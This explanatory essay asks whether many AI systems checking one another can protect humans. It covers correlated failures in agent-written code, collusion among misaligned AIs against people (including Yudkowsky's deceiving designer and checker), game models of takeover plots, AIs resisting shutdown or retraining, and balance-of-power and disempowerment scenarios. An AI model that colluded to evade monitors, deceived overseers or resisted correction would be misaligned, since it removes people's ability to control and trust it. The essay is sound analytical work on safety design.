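Software engineers have tried for decades to gain reliability from diversity. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programmers at two universities who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

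Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce up to 69 versions of the same program. Forty-eight passed an initial check, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

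Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies, so varying the language and the model was not enough to prevent it.

Voting still reduced failures. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

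Voting removed the unusual faults but not the common geometry mistake. One of the 48 programs had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Nearly all of them were probably failing on the same inputs, because two of their three members shared the geometry mistake.

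The benefit depends heavily on using different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. With five programs voting, the average share of problems solved rose from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting produced less than 30 percent of the expected gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

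A group of defensive AI systems could use diversity in the same way. If three models from different companies had to approve any order to shut down a power station, a fault like Astra's in one of them probably wouldn't decide the outcome. But voting would do little against a tendency that most models share, such as blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. A misaligned model is also harder to outvote than a faulty program, because it might hide its answer or try to persuade the others.

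Defenders can get more independence by adding checks that aren't language models. Ghanem recommends mathematical proofs and conventional software that looks for known kinds of flaws, because their blind spots don't come from the text that AI models learn from. These checks still depend on clear instructions. Some failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from instructions that could be read two ways. If operators never say whether protecting a network may include cutting off a hospital, ten defensive systems running different models could all guess wrong.

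## Would AI systems collude against humans?

AI systems with different aims might collude against people if each expected to gain more from a joint takeover than from staying loyal and could trust the others to keep the bargain. No group of AI systems is known to have tried this. In experiments, AI agents have colluded to raise prices, but mostly when the agents were few and similar. Developers can therefore probably make collusion harder, at least among systems roughly as capable as today's.

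AI systems collude when they make a deal to act against humans, which is different from failing together because of a shared weakness. Two guards who let a thief in for a share of the loot need nothing in common except a wish for the loot. Similarly, very different AI systems could make a deal, though shared training makes systems more alike, which may help them reach one.

### Karnofsky's objection

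Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a balance of power gives people no protection if the AI systems coordinate against them. If the systems in every company and government share an interest in removing humans from power, the outcome depends on the number and resources of all AIs compared with those of all humans, however evenly people have divided the systems up.

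A colluding population of AIs could be large even if none of them is smarter than a person. Karnofsky supposes that it takes 10^30 operations to train the first human-level system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. He expects colluding AIs to behave well most of the time, like people under a hated government who avoid hopeless uprisings and wait until enough of them can rise at once.

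In the simple model of attackers and defenders, a defending system that changes sides counts twice, because it leaves D and joins A. Suppose a rogue faction has 2 percent of the world's AI resources and the defenders have 98 percent, a lead of 49 to 1. If a third of the defenders' systems join the rogue faction, the lead falls to less than 2 to 1.

In that post, Karnofsky asks readers to assume that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate, and then considers what would follow. He doesn't argue that AIs would coordinate. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* criticizes the assumption because it requires smooth coordination across an enormous population, which humans with a common interest often fail to manage. Karnofsky treats the matter as unsettled in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He lists AI systems that check one another among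 his main reasons for hope, and says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90.

### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler thinks people can design groups of AI systems in which collusion would fail, even if every system is superintelligent and none is trustworthy. He argued this in a 2019 report and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects, 2025). Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged him to publish the idea. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that disrupt it, and matches them with ordinary design choices.

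| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Have several systems compete to propose answers |
| Defectors | The plot works without everyone | One defector ruins it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Reward critics for finding faults in the proposals |
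| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few channels | Connect only the parts that need to be connected |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't easily see | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems |
| Knowledge | All the systems know these facts about their situation | They lack this shared knowledge | Give each system only the information its task requires |

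Repeated interaction helps AI systems collude because they can retaliate against betrayal and build a reputation for keeping promises. A system that answers one question and then forgets it can do neither.

As an example of opposed aims, Karnofsky imagines several AIs that are rewarded only for finding security flaws. Each must find some that the others missed to score even moderately well. An AI that kept a flaw secret for a later takeover would give up a reward, and a competitor might report the flaw anyway.

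Readers of Drexler's argument doubted that developers could meet some of these conditions. Companies put many models on the internet, where it is hard to limit which ones communicate with each other. Copies of one model might have no reason to betray each other. Drexler accepted that copies may collude and said that designers should often count them as a single source of information. Another reader pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup in a large one. A larger group therefore makes a plot harder only if the plot needs nearly everyone.

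Drexler replied that he needs to find only one arrangement that prevents collusion, while anyone who calls collusion inevitable must show that every arrangement fails. He is right about the logic, but an arrangement protects people only if it is used. His design also assumes that someone controls what information each system gets and whom it can contact. A company can do that inside its own data centers. Nobody does it for the bank's AI, the cloud provider's AI and the army's AI, which have different owners, remember past events and can observe one another for years. Drexler's argument therefore supports a company's use of AI to check AI more than it supports a worldwide balance among independent systems.

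### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky expects systems much smarter than humans to find a way around any arrangement meant to stop them from colluding. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he predicted that if there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He repeated the point to Drexler in an online discussion that year. He thought it arrogant to suppose that people could set things up so that the systems chose to betray one another when all 20 would do better by cooperating.

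Yudkowsky argues that humans would be left out of the deal because they can't prove they will keep their promises or check whether an AI will keep its own. A sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict what another AI will do by examining its code. In his example, people ask one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. Unknown to them, the designer's only goal is to make staples and the checker's only goal is to make paperclips. If the designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, and the checker can verify that commitment, both AIs gain from deceiving the people.

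*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without assuming that AIs can read each other's code. Its analogy is a member of a small tribe who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, but they negotiate constantly, and each time they meet, one can trade away the tribe's offer for something better. If AIs can exchange a thousand proposals in the time a person takes to read one, humans would be in the tribe's position.

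Real cases are more mixed. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies in the nineteenth century, partly because both powers wanted a buffer between them, but it had to give up large territories. Bayesian Investor offers a comparison with cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care but have no say when people cooperate to have them spayed.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for systems that can verify each other's intentions, which today's models can't reliably do. The ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually, so people might catch clumsy attempts at collusion before more competent ones. These early warnings would be much less useful if the more capable systems waited to collude until they were confident of success.

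### Building the defenses first

Yudkowsky conceded to Drexler that fairly weak AI systems might fail to cooperate. But he asked how people could use such systems to keep stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler answered that systems too limited to take over could still be superb at engineering, planning and simulated attacks. People could use them to design and build strong defenses before dangerous systems existed. Acting first, defenders could gather as many physical resources as they needed and limit what any later opponent could get. Any plans a superintelligence made in such a world would have little effect.

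Yudkowsky thought it safer to build a single AI that works on one engineering problem and never thinks about other minds. AIs that watch one another have to reason about deception, the skill he least wanted them to have. Another participant expected careless developers to build a more general and more dangerous system long before anyone assembled Drexler's collection of specialists.

Another problem is that AI would design the defenses. The computer programmer Vitalik Buterin argues that defensive technology could defeat the misaligned AIs in AI 2027, a takeover scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that all the best AIs in that scenario belong to one coalition, so they could fail to produce any defense that would stop them. Drexler's plan avoids this only if people start while their AI systems are still too weak or too divided to form such a coalition.

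Time is probably the biggest difficulty, because organizations are already slow to install software patches and clean-air equipment. If dangerous systems arrived six months after useful ones, AI would have to speed up construction and installation as well as design.

### Do AIs with different goals have to be enemies?

Some people expect misaligned AIs to fight each other because their goals conflict. A participant in the same discussion argued that two AIs that each want to rebuild the universe in their own way are in a zero-sum game, and that any alliance between them would last only until one became strong enough to turn on the other.

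In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is always another's loss. The total is zero in a zero-sum game and one in Taylor's unit-sum games. Another participant replied that the two AIs aren't in such a game if humans might switch both of them off. For example, if each AI values ruling the universe at 1 and everything else at 0, their payoffs add up to 1 when one of them rules and 0 when both are switched off.

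| Outcome | Value to the first AI | Value to the second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI rules | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second AI rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls to 0 in the last row, so it isn't constant. The AIs could agree to defeat the humans and then toss a coin for the universe. That is worth 0.5 to each, compared with nothing if they betray each other and humans switch them both off. They would have no reason to cooperate only if their goals were exact opposites. If one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other wanted as few as possible, each would find its rival's victory as bad as its own victory was good, so a coin toss would be no better for either than letting the humans win.

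The first participant answered that humans are just a third contender, and that one AI might as easily join them against the other AI. This is a fair correction to the table, but it doesn't show that rivalry prevents collusion. When three players divide a fixed prize, any two of them can gain by shutting out the third. The result depends on which two can reach a deal and trust each other to keep it. Yudkowsky thinks AIs would be better at this than people.

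It also doesn't help people much if the AI systems turn on each other after they have won. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other throughout the Second World War and became open rivals soon afterwards, but they stayed allies until Germany surrendered.

A reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that partly aligned AIs would naturally ally around the human interests they share, leaving the fully misaligned systems to form a weaker alliance of convenience. The partly aligned AIs' flaws might also cancel out. If two AIs wanted to preserve humans, but one wanted to remove their pleasures and the other to intensify them, the obvious compromise would be to leave people as they are. This requires several AIs to be at least partly aligned, and in different ways, which shared training makes less likely.

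### Twenty AIs and one plot

Suppose 20 AI systems could try to take over the world together. If they succeeded, each would get 5 percent of the gains, and if they failed, they would all get nothing. With a 90 percent chance of success, each could expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percent of the gains. An AI that cares only about its expected share would therefore stay loyal if doing so guaranteed it a reward worth more than 4.5 percent of the gains.

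Paying all 20 systems that much would cost people 90 percent of everything. But if one report would ruin the plot, people need to win over only one system. Competition authorities use this method against price-fixing companies. In the United States, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution, so each member must worry that another will confess first.

If each AI has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The risk of a report also makes joining less attractive, because an AI that stays silent needs the other 19 to do the same. It can expect only 0.95^19 × 4.5 percent, or about 1.7 percent, so a much smaller reward would keep it loyal.

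| How the 20 systems decide | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| All 20 independently | 36% |
| In four groups of five copies, each group deciding as one | 81% |
| As 20 copies that all decide alike | 95% |

Twenty copies that decide alike protect people no better than one system would. A plot that can survive a few reports is also much safer for the plotters. With 20 independent systems, the chance of at most one report is 74 percent, and the chance of at most two is 92 percent. Drexler therefore wants systems in which any one critic can stop a plan.

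The plotters might not need all 20. If ten were enough, each would expect 9 percent, and the chance that all ten stayed silent would be about 60 percent. They could also recruit the systems least likely to report them. But the ten they left out would then have a strong reason to help the humans.

Whether an AI cares about its own share depends on its goals. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) discusses whether AIs will have "indexical" goals, which refer to the AI itself, such as "I control as much as possible". An AI with such a goal would value the plot at 4.5 percent. If all 20 AIs instead wanted AI systems in general to receive as much reward as possible, each would value the plot at 90 percent, because it wouldn't matter which of them benefited, and people could hardly offer them more. Karnofsky compares such AIs to humans who are willing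 to die for their country.

Karnofsky also worries that a critic might let a dangerous plan pass because it expects the AIs that end up in charge to reward it. A critic with a short time horizon wouldn't care about a reward ten years away, so he suggests mixing systems with different abilities, incentives and information. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* adds that the chance of collusion depends on the scale at which the AIs operate, how different their architectures are and whether their goals are unrelated. Karnofsky thinks such a mix could be useful even if far from perfect, since a small rise in the chance of getting caught can make deception much less attractive.

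The 5 percent chance of reporting is invented, and nobody knows the real numbers. An AI facing replacement would have less to lose by plotting. AIs must also have something to gain by staying loyal, which depends on whether they can trust people's promises.

### Experiments with pricing

Economists have studied collusion among AI agents mainly through prices. Two shops can both earn more by keeping their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Suppose a shop earns 10 a week while both keep prices high, 14 in a week when it alone undercuts, and 6 a week after the other retaliates. Undercutting gains it 4 once and then costs it 4 every week. If it values each week at a fraction d of the week before, undercutting doesn't pay when

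d ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5.

Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without ever making an agreement.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents collude and which differences between them prevent it. The agents, based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. After each round, each agent received its own sales and profit figures, but no information about how demand worked. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by instructing them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods. They compared the resulting prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could earn more by changing its price alone.

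| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2 to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
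| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit Drexler's conditions. Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, and it weakened when the agents had different time horizons or different information. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when the rival has cheated, so it can't threaten to retaliate.

Two results are less reassuring. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, although they took longer to settle on a price. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. If AI overseers behaved the same way, a weaker model checking a stronger one might learn to go along with it. But both models in this test came from the same family, so the result doesn't show how systems from rival developers would behave.

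Similarity also appears to matter in real markets. In 2024 the economist Stephanie Assad and her co-authors reported on German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

Developers could also encourage collusion without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions that two pricing agents shared, to help them earn more. Total profit barely changed, but the agents' prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. The new instructions also worked in markets the agents hadn't seen. Collusion can also be hard to undo. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that it can outlast the incentive that started it.

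### From prices to power

The pricing agents followed their instructions to earn as much as possible, and this harmed customers rather than the owners they worked for. The experiments show that AI agents can coordinate for mutual gain without an explicit agreement, but not that they would turn against the people they serve.

A takeover would also differ from price fixing. Sellers can retaliate later if they are undercut, and this threat keeps prices high. A plotter that gets reported to humans may have no later chance to retaliate, which should make a takeover plot more fragile than a price cartel. On the other hand, the plotters would gain vastly more and would have to succeed only once. The pricing agents also couldn't report a rival for a reward, so the experiments leave out the most important defense in the example of the 20 AIs.

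The results are therefore decent evidence that Drexler's conditions affect models like today's, but almost no evidence about Yudkowsky's superintelligences, which could verify one another's promises. A more relevant experiment would give agents from several developers a chance to gain together at their own users' expense, and offer a reward to any agent that reported the others. Researchers could vary the reward, the number of agents and the mix of models, and measure how often no agent reported the others.

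## Would a balance among AI systems protect humans?

A balance among AI systems would stop any one of them from ruling the rest, but it would protect humans only if some of the powerful systems served people or would lose something by harming them. Today people have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, research and fighting, people would need another source of influence, such as AI that is loyal to them, property that AI systems respect, or something to trade.

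### Who a balance protects

Great powers have often kept a balance among themselves at the expense of weaker peoples. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others. After two more partitions nothing was left, and Poland did not regain its independence until 1918. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa without inviting any African ruler.

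A balance of power sometimes helps a weak country, as it helped Siam, but only while that country's survival suits the strong countries. Similarly, two misaligned AI systems could split the world's electricity equally between themselves and leave humans none. They could do this without plotting against people, just by bargaining with each other and ignoring everyone else.

### AI that represents its owners

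The simplest argument that a balance among AI systems would protect humans is that aligned systems would bargain for their owners' interests. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* imagines an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had that share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their dominant position. Similarly, if humans owned 90 percent of the world's capital and their AI systems were aligned and as capable as any others, humans could expect to keep most of it.

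A balance among AI systems protects owners, but not necessarily other people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings might be unable to support themselves if AI took their jobs. An AI rented from a company also represents its user only as far as the company allows. Even owners lose this protection if most AI systems turn out to be misaligned.

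### Hanson's argument for law

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about AI's values and too little about its laws. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would care much more about low prices and protection from theft than about how the locals answer surveys on values. He argues that when robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be like those retirees, with few skills to sell but able to live well on their property if the robots respect it.

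Robots might respect human property because they would need property law among themselves. If the same law covered humans, robbing humans would weaken rules that the robots relied on. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson notes that workers could rob today's retirees but don't. The robbery would be hard to organize, and everyone would then fear being robbed next. Retirees also have friends and relatives who would warn and defend them.

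*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the idea that an AI gains from stealing property only if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what the human would produce with it. Suppose a farm is worth 100 to an AI that wants the land for solar panels, and the farmer's produce is worth 20 to it. If seizing the farm costs 30, the AI nets 70, which is more than 20, so it takes the farm. If other AI systems would refuse to deal with a thief, and this would cost the AI another 60, it would net only 10, so it leaves the farmer alone.

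The argument depends on whether other AI systems would feel threatened by a theft from humans. They might not, because the line between humans and AI is easy to see, so an AI could approve of robbing humans without expecting to be robbed next. A reader of Hanson's first post raised a different objection, that engineers who could make robots value obeying the law could also give them other good values.

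Even a perfectly enforced law wouldn't stop AI systems from outbidding people for land and energy. Hanson's retirees are comfortable only if their income rises as fast as the price of what they need.

### How law treated groups that lost power

| Group | What it had lost | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| British landowning aristocracy, from the 1870s | Much of its farm income and political control | Left most of its property alone, though taxes on inheritance rose |
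| Japanese samurai, 1870s | Their special military role | Replaced their stipends with bonds that usually paid less |
| Retirees today | Their wages | Protects their savings and most of their pensions |
| Jews in England, 1290 | Most of the wealth that the king had been taxing | Expelled them, and the king took their houses and the debts owed to them |
| Cherokee, 1830s | The military strength to resist the United States | The Supreme Court ruled in their favor in 1832, but the army removed them in 1838 |

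The groups that did best had close ties to the people who were gaining power. British aristocrats married into business families and sat in Parliament, and many former samurai worked for Japan's new government. Retirees vote, and most workers expect to retire one day. Jews in medieval England and the Cherokee were legally separate from the majority, so their neighbors could see them dispossessed without fearing for their own homes. A legal system can work well for powerful groups and still fail weaker ones. American courts went on protecting settlers' property while soldiers forced the Cherokee off their land.

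This fits a warning Hanson gave in a 1994 essay about digital copies of human minds. He wrote that violence is more common between separated groups, and advised letting such minds live, work and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. His later posts also assume that robots gain power gradually and lawfully. The historical cases support trusting law under these conditions more than they support trusting it in general.

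The aristocrats also show that owners can keep their property and still lose control. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* explains that the Industrial Revolution created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new companies in which landowners held no shares. Readers disagreed about how badly the aristocrats did, since many of their heirs are still rich. Losing control while staying rich would be tolerable for humans only as long as whoever was in control kept enforcing humans' property rights.

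### Legal rights for AI

Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they point out that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner who discovers that an AI is misaligned will switch it off or retrain it, so the AI has good reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game with the following payoffs.

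| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which humans and AI systems promise not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each such trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to either side than the 5,000 units it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

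That calculation assumes the trading continues. If each trade had a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the two sides could expect only about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each, and a surprise attack would be worth more. Even when trade is worth more than victory, a side that expects an attack should attack too, since attacking gives it 1,000 instead of nothing.

Rights would also make punishment possible. An AI that expects its owner to switch it off won't fear a fine, but one with savings might. *The case for AI property rights* adds that if an AI with rights wanted paperclips, it could work, invest and buy them, whereas an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose.

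It is less clear what humans could sell to an AI that does everything better. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for something more valuable. But if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, it would gain more by taking their share than by hiring them.

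In an interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), the host Daniel Filan objected that human wages might be too low to live on, and that explaining a job to a human might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. He also said people should be "medium worried" that an AI might use what it earns from trade to prepare for war.

Salib gives Guatemala as an example of peace between unequal powers, since the United States could easily seize its resources but prefers to buy them. The example is only partly reassuring, because in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had taken land from an American fruit company.

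### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose their influence without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If AI replaced workers, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

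Governments would change for a similar reason. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens the same way. If it also had AI police and soldiers, it would no longer need human ones, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford food or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would rely entirely on a government that no longer needed them.

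Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument unconvincing, because some humans would still own capital that would earn them a large income after wages disappeared. He thinks the more convincing versions need AI to be misaligned or power to be concentrated in a few people. One reply is that formal ownership can stop giving the owner control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. However, Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, so British kings didn't lose their power in a slow drift that nobody noticed.

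Davidson is probably right that AI that reliably served its owners would protect them. His reply offers much less to everyone else, since he expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in these scenarios, their assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment could instead lead voters to stop that progress while their votes still mattered.

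### Competition that removes people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* how competition could displace people even if no company wanted that. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff better than humans do, and those that keep human managers grow more slowly and fall behind. Defenders who had to wait for human approval would fall behind in the same way. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business. People get cheap goods for years, until the companies use up the farmland, water and air that humans need but machines don't.

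Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and that person catches up. Similarly, making one company's AI safe wouldn't change the outcome if another company took its place. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align individual systems.

One objection is that an aligned company could automate just as fully and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. This is a good objection if the shareholders can tell what their company is doing. In Critch's story they can't, because training has given the management software goals that nobody fully understands, and the board can't tell whether the company is serving people or keeping them quiet. Competition makes this problem more likely, because a company that stops to check loses ground to its rivals.

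### Wars that don't target humans

A balance can also hold while its members fight in ways that kill bystanders. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly during the Cold War, and neither came to dominate the world, but more than two million people died in the Korean War. AI systems fighting over computers might bomb power stations that also supply hospitals, or spread malware that shuts down water pumps. This could happen even if every system obeyed its owners, since governments would use aligned AI to fight wars.

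### Why peace between humans and AI could be hard to keep

War destroys things that both sides want, so both sides usually have reason to make a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this idea, the bargaining model of war, to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. For example, if each side has a 50 percent chance of winning everything and the war would destroy 20 percent of it, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent of the original total, to each side. Both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent.

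A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI's abilities are hard to measure and humans and AI have never fought a war.

Fast shifts in power can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds of winning. Suppose humans and an AI share resources that produce 1 unit a year for ten years. War would destroy 20 percent of this output, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning if they fight this year, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on.

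- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 units.
- If they wait, they can get at most 1 unit this year. From next year on, the AI could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 units a year from fighting, so it won't accept less, and humans can get at most 0.44. Their ten-year total is at most 1 + 9 × 0.44 = 4.96 units.

Humans therefore do better to fight now, even if the AI gives them everything in the first year. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 6 units and the AI 4 to a war this year, from which the AI can expect only 2.4. But the AI would have no reason to keep the deal once it was stronger. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, they could get up to 7.12 units by waiting, so peace would be possible.

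Some concessions would themselves shift power between humans and an AI. Letting the AI improve itself would make it stronger, and if the AI accepted an off switch, humans would gain power over it. Goldstein expects both concessions to be hard to negotiate.

A war might also be hard to limit. Enemies often stop at obvious lines, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. They may stop at a coastline, for example, or stop short of using nuclear weapons. Many of these lines work because both sides have something similar to protect, as when each side spares the other's cities to save its own. But an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centers may be in human cities.

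In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too, which is hard to believe of an enemy nobody has fought before.

### What would make a balance protective

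The most important condition for a balance among AI systems to protect humans is that aligned systems hold a large share of the world's computing power and serve many people rather than a few owners. Property rights and trade help mainly while someone strong enough to enforce them wants to. People would also do best to secure a share of AI companies, or of the taxes on them, while those companies and their governments still need workers and voters, because later people would have little to offer in return.

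Property law is more likely to keep protecting humans if they and AI systems use the same banks, courts and land registries, because cancelling human claims would then put AI claims in doubt too. Some farmland, water and energy would have to be reserved for people, since the law would otherwise let AI systems buy it all. Requirements for human oversight would have to bind every major competitor, or the companies that obeyed them would shrink.

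Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI improves and measuring its abilities better, so that neither side suddenly loses power or badly misjudges the other. He also suggests giving AI systems a separate territory, possibly in Antarctica, to create a border that both sides could recognize. That would make a war easier to limit, but it would also separate AI from human society. Hanson's argument and the fate of the Cherokee are reasons to think such separation is dangerous for the weaker side. Building data centers away from cities, with their own power supply, would protect bystanders without keeping AI systems out of human markets and courts.

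## Does defense against rogue AI require central control?

Defense against rogue AI currently requires central control of only a few things, such as the largest data centers and the supply of made-to-order DNA. Surveillance of nearly everyone would be necessary only if ordinary people could build a catastrophic AI at home and no other defense could stop or undo the harm. In that case, whoever ran the surveillance might become as dangerous as the AI.

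Having many AI systems doesn't remove this dilemma, because some harms need only one attacker. As Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, once a recipe for a rogue AI is public, one or a few genocidal people are enough to build one. Stopping every such person would take more power over ordinary people than any government has today, and a dictator could use the same power to crush opponents.

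### Bostrom's preventive policing

Bostrom (2019) turns to surveillance because he finds milder remedies for his vulnerable world inadequate. Censorship can't stop people from rediscovering a dangerous idea, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter somebody who is willing to die. Making people less violent would also help surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would require hundreds of attackers or just one.

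Bostrom concludes that only preventive policing and global governance would protect against most such dangers. Preventive policing means that a state can reliably intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output.

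The AI would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would face 800,000 false alarms a day. It would also have to be aligned, since a misaligned system in that position could watch everyone who might resist it.

If one pathogen can kill billions, it isn't enough for most countries to police their citizens, because a plotter could move to a country that refuses to. Global governance would make such countries cooperate and would stop governments from using the pathogen themselves. Bostrom notes that a single superpower could in theory achieve the same by imposing its own scheme on the rest of the world.

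Bostrom also warns that his own remedies could be dangerous. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and make everyone else afraid to be unusual. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

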